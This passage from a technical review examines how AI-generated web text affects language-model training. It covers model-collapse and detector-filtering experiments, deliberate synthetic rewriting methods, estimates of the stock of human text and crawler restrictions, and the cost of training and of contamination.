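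| All | 2.4 to 2.6 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.8 to 1.3 | 3.5 to 2.7 |

When half the data came from the pool, each model became much better at the other's subject without getting noticeably worse at its own. Each had learned from the generated text some of what the other had learned from human data. The models got worse at their own subjects, especially mathematics, when all the data came from the pool. Vu and colleagues found similar patterns with smaller models over 15 generations and with three models instead of two.

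This experiment is some evidence that AI text on the web can be useful for training. A page written by a rival's chatbot may contain facts from books or licensed archives that a developer doesn't have. But the comparison favours AI text, because the science model was given either generated mathematics or none. The researchers didn't test how much better it would have done with the human-written problems.

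The models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues measured the similarity of the models' answers using embeddings. When half the data came from the pool, similarity between the two models' answers to science prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.88 over 15 generations. With no generated text, it fell slightly, to 0.70. If the same thing happens on the web, the benefit should shrink over time, because each model's text will contain less information that the others lack.

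### Filtering out AI text with a detector

In most of these experiments, the researcher knows which texts a model wrote, but a developer with a web crawl has to guess. Drayson and colleagues tested whether a detector can identify AI text accurately enough to prevent the decline.

They trained a detector on texts from 27 language models. It classified about 95% of similar texts correctly, and 86% of a harder set that covered unfamiliar subjects and included text from GPT-4, which it hadn't seen in training. They then used its estimates to decide how often to include each document in the training set. If q is the estimated probability that a model wrote a document, the document's weight is proportional to

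(1 − q)^b

where b is at least 1. With b = 1, a document that the detector considers 10% likely to be AI text gets nine times the weight of one it considers 90% likely. Larger values of b increase this difference. The method doesn't require a cut-off, so a human document that looks somewhat like AI text can still get into the training set.

They applied the method to a mixture with equal amounts of human and generated text. After nine generations, GPT-2's perplexity was 26% lower than without the method when the generated text came from unrestricted random sampling. In the three other combinations of model and generation method, the improvement was 1.5% to 4.5%. The 26% improvement came with the least coherent generated text, where a detector has the most to remove.

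The method also gave better results than training on the human documents alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful, but repeated training on human text may explain part of the improvement. Their method samples documents with repetition and draws one and a half times as many as the mixture contains. The model therefore trained on three times as many documents as there were human ones, and extra passes over human text can lower loss even without synthetic text.

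Detectors also tend to do worse on the real web than on test collections, as Open Pangram did on bilingual pages. A developer who relied on a similar detector would discard a lot of human text in languages that already have little of it.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, proposed scoring whole batches of documents instead of single ones, so that errors on individual documents would average out. Their score combines how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare word sequences appear and how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability. In a small test on repetitive text they wrote by hand, vocabulary variety alone tracked the share of bad text slightly better than the combined score.

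They then tested whether removing the highest-scoring batches would restore a model's knowledge of facts. They wrote eight facts about fictional people and things, mixed them into a small collection that was 70% contaminated, and fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on it. The model recalled all eight facts when the contamination was hand-written and seven when a language model had written it. Removing batches improved neither result, but there was almost nothing to restore.

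Myakala and colleagues attribute this result to a flaw in their design. The collection had only 37 batches and the model trained for 40 steps, so it saw each fact often enough to memorise it despite the contamination. The result is therefore not evidence that contamination is harmless. The test does illustrate a danger of filtering, because when they removed three-quarters of the batches, they also removed some of the facts, and recall fell to six in one case and five in the other.

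### Comparing web crawls by date

Developers can use the spread of AI text as a natural experiment by training identical models on web crawls from before and after ChatGPT's release. The company Hugging Face did this while building a public training set, and describes the results in *FineWeb*. Its researchers filtered and deduplicated 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024 in the same way. For each snapshot, they trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on different random samples of 27 billion tokens, then compared average benchmark scores across snapshots.

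Hugging Face estimated how much AI text each snapshot contained by counting expressions that ChatGPT uses a lot, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". They were about equally common in every snapshot until early 2023 and then became much more frequent. Models trained on the most recent snapshots still did well. Hugging Face concluded that AI text didn't seem to do drastic harm in training runs of this size and might even help, but warned that this may not hold for much larger runs.

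Several things other than the quality of AI text as training material could explain the good scores. Common Crawl changes which sites it visits and how, so the recent snapshots may contain better human pages. Scores varied widely even among snapshots from before ChatGPT. Hugging Face looked for causes in the most common web addresses and in test leakage, but found no conclusive explanation.

Benchmarks may also favour models trained on chatbot prose. Many benchmarks consist of short questions with clear answers, and chatbots write a lot of text in that form. A model trained on such text could score higher because the questions look familiar, while becoming worse at predicting other kinds of human writing. Loss on human text from before 2022 would measure any such decline better than benchmark scores.

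The biggest limitation is that the snapshots contained little AI text. Based on the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report, about 7% of pages contained any in April 2024. If 7% of the 27 billion training tokens taught the model nothing, the loss would rise by only about 0.009, or less than half a percent, under the corrected Chinchilla constants. The large, unexplained differences between snapshots would easily hide such a small effect. The experiment can therefore rule out severe poisoning by small amounts of AI text, which is the version of the claim that spread in the press in 2023, but it couldn't have detected ordinary dilution.

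The same experiment would be more sensitive on a more recent snapshot. At an AI share of 24%, completely worthless AI text would raise the loss by about 0.034, nearly four times as much. Researchers would still need to separate the effect of AI text from other changes in the crawl. They could, for example, remove suspected AI pages from one copy of the snapshot and an equal number of similar human pages from another.

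### Where small experiments can mislead

Most of the experiments probably exaggerate the harm from any one piece of AI text. The models that wrote the training text had between 9 million and 27 billion parameters, and many of them made mistakes that no current chatbot would. One TinyStories model, trained after earlier models' output had replaced all the original text, wrote of "Grandma's possibilitant". People also discard some bad chatbot output before posting the rest. Eight to fifteen generations is already more than the web is likely to have gone through since 2022, so the number of generations in the experiments is less of a problem.

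The experiments may understate the harm in other ways. Shumailov and colleagues, Drayson and colleagues, and Vu and colleagues all fine-tuned models already pretrained on large amounts of human text, and fine-tuning changes only part of what a model has learned. A model trained on the same AI text throughout pretraining would have learned less from human text to limit the damage. *Strong Model Collapse* also predicts that synthetic data can harm larger models more, so good results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

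A more serious problem is that nearly all the reported results are averages, which can hide where a model got worse. When SmolLM2 trained on text from beam search, its perplexity became nearly seven times as high, but the share of tokens it guessed correctly fell only from 48% to 44%. Accuracy changed little because it counts only the model's first guess, while most of the damage was that the model gave far too little probability to the less expected words that people also use.

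An image experiment in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* produced a similar result even though the original data stayed in the training set. The researchers trained a series of models to generate faces. Error rose only slowly, and the later models still produced both men and women, but glasses and other accessories largely disappeared from the faces they generated. A later model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had kept the ability to draw them.

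Text models may lose facts in the same way. Myakala and colleagues cite research on "knowledge collapse" in which models trained on generated text kept writing fluent, confident prose long after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. Readers and quality filters would have trouble noticing this decline.

Average loss isn't sensitive enough to reveal such a change either. Suppose a fact comes up once in every million tokens, and a model's probability of giving the correct answer falls from 50% to 0.5%. The loss on that token rises by ln 100, or about 4.6, but the average loss rises by less than 0.000005. If the model lost a thousand such facts, its average loss would rise by only 0.0046, too little to show after rounding in most of the tables above. To find out whether AI text has this effect, researchers would have to test models on facts grouped by how rarely they appear in the training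 data.

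## Training experiments with synthetic text made on purpose

When developers generate training text on purpose, they choose the source documents, the instructions and the checks. They usually have a model rewrite human documents in another form. The main questions are whether models trained on the rewritten text learn more from the same human documents, and how much computation the rewriting takes.

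### How rewriting works

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, gives one of the more detailed accounts of making synthetic training text. The team took 99 Common Crawl snapshots, removed near-duplicates and used three classifiers to sort the documents by quality. A 12-billion-parameter model then rewrote the lowest-quality documents in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter while keeping the useful information.

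Nemotron-CC used a language model to generate more text about the facts in its best web documents. It used five separate prompts to produce a Wikipedia-style version, a short clear passage, an extract of the knowledge in the text, a list of key facts, and questions with answers. It split long documents into segments first, because the model tended to oversimplify long passages. The process produced about 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens from 451 billion tokens of good web text.

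A program then discarded unfinished outputs and those under 50 tokens, and deleted stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:". It didn't check the rewrite's facts against the source. For the question format, the researchers added the questions and answers to the end of the original passage, so the model trained on both together.

The finished dataset mixes 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text with 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from this dataset. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Across ten benchmarks, the average difference was only 0.5 points. The two companies' other training data also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rewriting.

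### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran a more controlled comparison at Meta. They trained about 600 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, comparing models that differed only in their mixture of human and synthetic text. The human text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten as clean prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbook chapters. The textbook prompts contained only keywords or an outline, so most of the content had to come from what the model had learned in training.

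The table compares 1-billion-parameter models trained on each mixture with one trained on web text alone, using their loss on 14 kinds of English text and on Wikipedia articles.

| Synthetic text | One-third of tokens | Two-thirds of tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web pages | Clearly better | Clearly better | No significant gain |
| Generated textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Worse | Much worse |

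With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone in a fifth to a tenth of the training. The loss curve is so flat that even this large speed-up corresponds to a small difference in loss. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, going from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.09, so a mixture that trains five times as fast would have a loss about that much lower than web text alone after 100 billion tokens.

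The speed-up would probably be smaller for a developer who already filters web text well, since rewriting an unfiltered page also cleans it. Roberts and colleagues ran most of their rewriting experiments on educational web pages. They found that rewriting a different filtered collection helped less, and suggest that good source text leaves less room for improvement.

Kang and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to each mixture to estimate its loss floor. Every mixture of web and synthetic text had a lower estimated floor than web text alone, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that a fixed share of synthetic data raises the floor. The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the theory assumes that real data come from the same source as the test, while Kang and colleagues tested on books, articles and other collections, some of which an unfiltered web crawl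 matches poorly. Vocabulary alone can't explain the gain, though, because the crawl's word frequencies were closer to the test's than those of any synthetic set. The floors are also extrapolations to infinitely large models and datasets. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed, because the textbook results resembled what the theory predicts.

In a further search with about 400 models, the best share of clean-prose rewrites was around 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often under 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The 30% figure is approximate because the search tested no share between 20% and 50%.

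### What the rewriting itself contributes

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) tested several explanations for why rewriting helps. The paper comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, and presents BeyondWeb, a rewriting method that is part of the company's product. In its main result, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb needed 23 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection.

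That 7.7-fold difference overstates the effect of rewriting, because BeyondWeb started from selected high-quality pages. The difference was 2.7-fold when BeyondWeb was compared with NVIDIA's rewrites of high-quality pages. Both figures count only the tokens used in training, not the computation spent on rewriting.

The smaller experiments in the paper are more informative. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. Half of those tokens were usually good web text, and the researchers varied the rest.

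| Other half of the training text | Average score on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| New web text of the same quality | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of web text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the web text | 46.7% |
| Rewrites of low-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Rewrites of the same good web text | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

New web text gave only 0.7 points more than repeating the old text, while rewriting the old text gave 3.7 points more. Rewriting may have helped more because the rewriting model had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and added some of that information to the text. Maini and colleagues therefore compared four rewriting models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The model with the lowest benchmark scores of its own produced the most useful text, which suggests that a rewriter's general knowledge matters little once it can rewrite competently.

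The rewriter's size also made little difference beyond a certain point. Models trained on text from rewriters with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. Kang and colleagues likewise found that a 70-billion-parameter rewriter did no better than one with 8 billion, and did worse at producing clean prose.

Rewrites might also raise scores because their question-and-answer format resembles that of benchmarks. To test this, Maini and colleagues raised the share of human-written conversations, forums and FAQs in the training set from about 4% to 50%. The average score rose by only 0.9 points. Format could still account for more than that, because rewrites can resemble an exam more closely than a forum does. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, so their results are better evidence against this explanation.

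### A scaling law that charges for rewriting

Rewriting uses computation that a developer could otherwise spend on training. Roberts and colleagues count both:

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

The first term is the usual training compute. In the second, Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter and R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. For each token it writes, the rewriter needs about two operations per parameter to read a source token and two to write the new one, if the rewrite is as long as its source. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter.

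If a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters produces 32% of the training tokens, rewriting adds about 73% to the compute needed to train a model with 500 million parameters, but less than 2% for a model with 22 billion. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, rewriting adds 21% regardless of their size.

By the same rates, rewriting text for NVIDIA's dataset took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, because the model had to read each good document once per prompt. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³, so rewriting would add around 15%. NVIDIA can also reuse the text for later models.

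To predict the benefit, Roberts and colleagues let the loss floor depend on R:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The formula models the test as a mix of material typical of human text, with weight λₙ, and material typical of rewrites, with weight λₛ. The constant ρₙ measures how much of the human-type material the rewrites contain, and ρₛ measures how much of the rewrite-type material human text contains. As R grows, the λₙ term rises and the λₛ term falls. In the simplest case, with no overlap, the floor is lowest when R = λₛ/(λₙ + λₛ). For example, if 30% of the test's weight is on rewrite-type material, 30% of the training tokens should be rewrites. For very large models, the resources needed for rewriting hardly matter, so the best share of rewrites approaches the one that gives the lowest floor.

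Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The training text was educational web pages and rewrites of them by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, as maths explanations, FAQs, tables and tutorials. On general text, the estimated best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²², where it levelled off. For question answering it was heading towards 77%, and for maths and code it reached 100%.

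They then trained a model with 22 billion parameters using 10²² operations, 33 times the largest budget used in the fit. Its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction. The 32% mixture also did better than shares of 0%, 50% and 100%, the only others they tested at that size.

### Whether a model can outdo its rewriter

Rewriting would be of little use to the leading laboratories if a model could never surpass the one that wrote its training text. The 22-billion-parameter model beat SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the training computation. The table shows some of these results in bits per byte, a measure of loss that can be compared between models that use different tokens. Lower values are better.

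| Test text | No rewrites | 32% rewrites | The rewriter, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Filtered web pages | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.897 |
| Research papers | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Computer code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 kinds | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Rewrites account for only part of this success. The model trained without rewrites beat SmolLM2 on 6 of the 16 kinds. Rewrites added four more, each by less than 0.01. Both large models had about 13 times as many parameters as SmolLM2, and most of SmolLM2's computation went into training on 11 trillion tokens. A larger model trained on less text often reaches the same loss with less computation, so rewriting isn't the main reason for the tenfold saving.

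SmolLM2 kept a slightly better average almost entirely because of code. Without code, the two averages differ by less than 0.001. Code also accounts for a third of the total improvement from rewriting. The educational web pages contained little code, but SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of it, so the rewrites probably carried over some of SmolLM2's knowledge of code. The 0.010 improvement on Wikipedia is a better guide to how much rewriting adds when the human text is already good.

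The human documents in these experiments all came from web files dated before 2023, which Roberts and colleagues chose to limit AI-generated text. Because the experiments tested rewriting only on mostly human text, they don't show whether it would work as well on a crawl with more AI-generated text.

### Gains without new facts

A model can improve by training on rewrites of its own training data, even though a model can't write down facts it has never learned. Roberts and colleagues tested this with 5 billion tokens of human text. For each model size, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over that text. They then taught it to rewrite by training it on another model's rewrites of 1,000 documents, 7 million tokens in all, so it got little outside knowledge. They trained a new model on a mixture of the original text and the rewriter's output.

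At every size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of human text and rewrites had a lower loss than the best run on human text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. At the largest budget, the model trained only on human text went through it 24 times and finished with a loss of 1.512 bits per byte. Its best checkpoint, saved before overfitting set in, had a loss of 1.241. With 71% rewrites, the loss was about 1.165.

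Under the compute formula, that mixture allows just under five passes over the human text. The model then avoids most of the repetition penalty and also trains once on about 58 billion tokens of rewrites. Training on rewrites alone gave only 1.264, so the original text was still necessary.

The rewriters were fairly poor, and when two other models compared their rewrites with SmolLM2's, the best rewriter won only 39% of the time. On question answering, the largest models did better without rewrites until the budget exceeded six passes, and the smallest did better without them at nearly every budget. Self-made rewrites are therefore most useful to a developer who has run short of human text but has plenty of computation.

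The gain is possible because training extracts only part of what a text contains. Yu and Xiong give the example of a sentence stating that the US military developed the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, in the 1950s and 1960s. Their generator turned it into a question and answer about the method's origin. The fact is the same, but the new version, unlike the original sentence, trains the model to retrieve it from a question.

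### Writing text for its learning value

Yu and Xiong went further and trained the generator to write what the current model had yet to learn. Their method, SynPro, uses reinforcement learning with three scores. One model rates the quality of the writing, other checks compare the output with its source, and the remaining score estimates how much the text would help:

learning value = loss on the text before the update − loss on the text after the update

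The update is a short period of training on a reference collection of varied tasks. If it makes a candidate text easier to predict, training on the text and training on the tasks would change the model in similar ways. To a first-order approximation, training on the text should then help with the tasks. This method needs only two loss measurements per text, while the direct method would need a separate training step for each text. When the model stops improving, the generator is trained again and writes a new batch. The process took three rounds.

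Yu and Xiong found the gain of 3.4 to 5.2 times the effective tokens of plain repetition in models given only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They measured the gain by benchmark accuracy, which the question-and-answer format could inflate, but loss on ordinary text also fell. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.77 on held-out web text, compared with 2.86 after repetition. When they built the generator from an earlier version of the model itself, a 400-million-parameter model still got 4.8 times the effective tokens, compared with 5.2 when they used an outside model.

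Training and running the generator took 27% of all computing time for the 400-million-parameter model and 19% for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. The share fell because the generator stayed the same size. The largest model had 2 billion parameters and was trained with 4 billion tokens of human text, so whether the method works with trillions of tokens is unknown.

The experiments also show how much inaccurate rewriting reduces the benefit of synthetic text. Before reinforcement learning, only 34.8% of the generator's question-and-answer outputs were faithful to their sources, and 57% had wrong or unsupported answers. Afterwards, 96.1% were faithful. The judge used to measure this also supplied the training reward, but a separate count of names carried over from the source improved too. In the 400-million-parameter setting, text from the untrained generator was still worth 2.1 times as much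 as repetition, so its errors didn't cancel the benefit. Text from the fully trained generator was worth more than twice as much as text from the untrained one.

### Output that a program has checked

In mathematics and programming, a developer can check whether an answer is correct instead of whether it matches a source. A program called a verifier compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code on test cases.

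*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training on checked model output at scale. DeepSeek trained a pretrained model by reinforcement learning, using automatic checks of its maths answers and code, without first showing it worked examples. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later had a related model write several solutions to each of many problems, kept the correct ones and used about 600,000 of these reasoning examples to train the final R1 model. In the experiments on web contamination, unselected model output produced no comparable improvement.

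Generating text and keeping only what passes a check can take more computation than training on it. Suppose a solution is 5,000 tokens long and one attempt in eight is correct. Writing eight attempts takes about 80,000 operations per parameter, and training once on the accepted solution takes 30,000. If only one attempt in a hundred is correct, writing takes 33 times as much computation as training. Each useful token therefore takes more computation when a developer wants a model to learn from harder problems. Rewriting existing text with a model of the same size takes only two-thirds as much computation as training on the result.

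Automatic checks also miss some errors. A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a program can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs. If these mistakes pass every time, repeated training can make them more common, as in the theory of imperfect verifiers.

### What developers disclose

About 30% of NVIDIA's public dataset is synthetic, according to the company's figures. The share used to train a model can be higher or lower, because developers give some sources more weight and add other data. According to Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 (December 2024), a 14-billion-parameter model, 40% of the training tokens were synthetic and another 15% were rewritten web text. Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft credits such text with improving reasoning but acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts.

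Less public information is available about the largest models. Maini and colleagues list Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers reported using rewritten text or benefiting from it, but don't give the share of training data it made up. According to Kang and colleagues, Meta has described a separate stage of training on synthetic reasoning data, between pretraining and post-training. These statements show that several leading developers add AI text on purpose, but not how much of the models' improvement came from it.

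### Where the gains run out

Adding more rewrites in a single style eventually stops helping. Maini and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens and found that the advantage of simple question-and-answer rewrites levelled off, while a wider range of formats kept helping. Roberts and colleagues cite a study in which the gains from synthetic maths text flattened at about 300 billion tokens. Even SynPro's output was somewhat more predictable than human text. Collections of rewrites also contain more semantic duplicates than ordinary web text, so a developer can't get more useful data indefinitely by rewriting the same documents.

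All of these rewriting experiments also depend on human text that no model had rewritten before. Kang and colleagues studied only one round of generation, and SynPro returned to the original documents in each round. None of them tested what happens over several generations, when each model trains on text rewritten by the previous one. If a source page is AI-written, a faithful rewrite will preserve its mistakes.

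Most subjects have nothing like a proof checker or software test. A judge can compare a rewritten history article with its source, but can't tell from the source whether the history is right. For medical advice or legal argument, experts may disagree, and paying them to review trillions of tokens is impractical. Developers can still use rewriting to get more training value from human-written text in these subjects, but they have no cheap way to get reliable new knowledge from a model's own output.

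## Estimates of data supply and of what each model generation costs

A developer can make up for AI text in a web crawl by collecting more human text, as long as enough human text remains. Epoch AI estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It estimates with 80% confidence that a single training run will first be large enough to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

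### How Epoch AI estimated the stock

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that Google's search index holds 250 billion pages, with an interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that combined the uncertainties gave a median of 510 trillion.

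Much of that text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that a developer can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They then multiplied the usable amount by up to five, because a developer can train on the same text several times. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and using those three times gives 300 trillion. By this arithmetic, only about 100 trillion tokens of the stock are distinct text, and the rest are repeats.

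The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion tokens, close to the size of the stock, and the median estimate for when they reach it is 2028. Epoch AI expects developers to use up the stock sooner, by 2027, if they train small models on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter.

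The most recent update, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), keeps the same range for the stock and says that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. It also forecasts slower growth in demand for human text, because developers are moving computation into reinforcement learning. According to the report, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. Images, audio and video could enlarge the stock tenfold or more if models learn as much from them as from text.

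In 2022 the same group predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It then raised its estimate of the stock about fivefold, after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections. It raised the estimate by another factor of two to five to allow for training on the same text more than once. The predicted date moved four years later because training methods had improved, while the web had changed little.

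AI text hardly affects the estimated date when developers will run out of human-written text. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the web's text grows by between 0% and 10% a year, far more slowly than training sets. Even if AI text had replaced all new human text from 2024 onwards, cutting the growth of the human stock from 10% a year to zero, developers would run out only about half a year earlier.

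Running out of new text would not stop progress immediately, because a developer could keep enlarging its models while training them on the same text. Using the Chinchilla formula, Epoch AI calculates that the gain could equal that from up to 100 times more computation used in the usual way, after which performance would plateau whether or not the web contained AI text.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

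Some of the stock belongs to site owners who don't want developers to have it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 websites that supplied text to three public training sets, checking each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens from sites that completely barred at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% to 5–7%. Among the sites that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%. Terms of service restricted 45–55% of all tokens in some way.

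The robots.txt figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counts even if it bars only one crawler. Among the largest sources of one training set, owners barred OpenAI's crawler from 26% of tokens, Google's AI crawler from 10% and Meta's from 4%. A robots.txt file also has no legal force, and most crawlers ignore terms of service. Blocking has since become easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites.

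These restrictions may affect the mix of text more than the amount. News sites led the change, and owners of large ones barred crawlers from nearly 45% of their tokens, up from 3% a year earlier. Longpre and colleagues suggest that crawls that obey the restrictions will shift towards shopping sites and organisations' sites. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was unusually common on .com addresses and small-business sites. A crawl that respects robots.txt could therefore contain a growing share of AI text even if nobody published any more of it.

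Crawlers also miss text they are allowed to collect. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, estimates that each Common Crawl snapshot he examined left out tens of millions of good pages whose addresses the crawler already had. At 1,750 tokens a page, that is less than 0.2 trillion tokens per snapshot, so collecting these pages would barely extend the supply. Better site selection could make crawling much more efficient, though. In a simulation, a crawler that sampled three pages from each site and then fully crawled the best sites collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per page fetched as one that crawled every site to the same depth.

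### What developers pay for text and tasks

Developers rarely publish what they pay for text. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI and Google as racing to secure good text and sometimes paying for it. Reuters reported the same year that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. As a piracy settlement, this is a poor guide to the price of a training licence.

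Developers also pay specialists to write and grade answers for post-training. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor is one of the largest suppliers of such work. Its annualised revenue reached $2 billion, double the figure of four months earlier, and it pays contractors 60% to 70% of what it bills, according to Outlook Business's *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

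Text written by paid professionals would be too expensive to replace web text. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour and types 40 words a minute would cost about $125,000 per million tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million lower-paid writers, typing eight hours a day, could produce 70 trillion words in a year for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

A newer expense is the training environment, a simulated workplace such as a copy of a shopping site or a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter, and most put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much. One company estimates that developers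 spend about $2,400 on computation for each task, so a cheap task with a faulty grader can waste more on computation than it saves on the purchase price.

These payments show that some human knowledge is becoming more expensive to acquire. Developers buy tasks and expert answers because the web never contained many of them, so contamination isn't the obvious reason for the increase.

### Where the money goes

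| Part of the cost | Published estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47% to 67% of development cost for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra (Epoch AI, 2024) |
| Research staff | 29% to 49% |
| Energy | 2% to 6% |
| Final training runs | 10% to 23% of spending on research computing (Denain and Wu, 2026) |
| Training environments | Over $1 billion a year under discussion at Anthropic (Barber and Denain) |
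| Filtering web text | No separate figure |
| Generating synthetic text | Included in research computing, with no separate figure |

The row on final training runs comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went into training the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 23% of it at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

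*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, a post by the blogger ddkang, argues that high-quality human data for post-training costs more than the computation. Barber and Denain say that spending on computation is still far larger than spending on environments. The two claims are compatible because the first compares human data with the marginal cost of training, while the second compares environments with all research computing. OpenAI's spending on research computing may reach $19 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 figure.

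Generating synthetic text is probably a noticeable expense, since rewriting alone would add around 15% to the training computation in the earlier NVIDIA example.

Estimates of how fast training costs are rising agree fairly well. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data through July 2026, shows the most expensive run costing about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, or about a doubling each year. But a new generation doesn't always take more training compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had increased it about 100-fold with each numbered GPT model until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5.

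### How much contamination could add

None of these estimates gives the cost of contamination separately. Denain and Wu group even deliberately generated synthetic data with experiments, and none of the others has an entry for AI text collected by accident. The best available substitute is to convert the effect of dilution into an equivalent amount of computation, and then into money.

If 24% of a training set taught the model nothing, a developer would need 1.32 times as many tokens, and so 1.32 times the compute, as calculated earlier. According to Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, compute grows by a factor of 1.32 in about two months.

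Fivefold annual growth from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to August 2026 amounts to an increase of about 400-fold, or 8.7 doublings. Offsetting the dilution would take 0.4 of a doubling, about 5% of the total. That is probably too high, because it rests on the pessimistic assumption that 24% of the text is worthless. If the worthless share is 6%, offsetting it would take a 1.06-fold increase, or less than two weeks of growth.

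*AI in 2030* finds that training compute for notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The leading language models were on a similar path before the web contained much AI text, which also suggests that the growth has another cause. Developers were enlarging models and training sets because scaling laws predicted better performance, and they would have done so even if the data had been perfectly clean.

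A 32% increase in the $500 million OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 would have been $160 million, or about 3% of its spending on research computing. If every experiment had also needed 32% more computation, the total increase would have been $1.6 billion. That is an upper limit, because much of the research computing was for work that doesn't involve training on web text.

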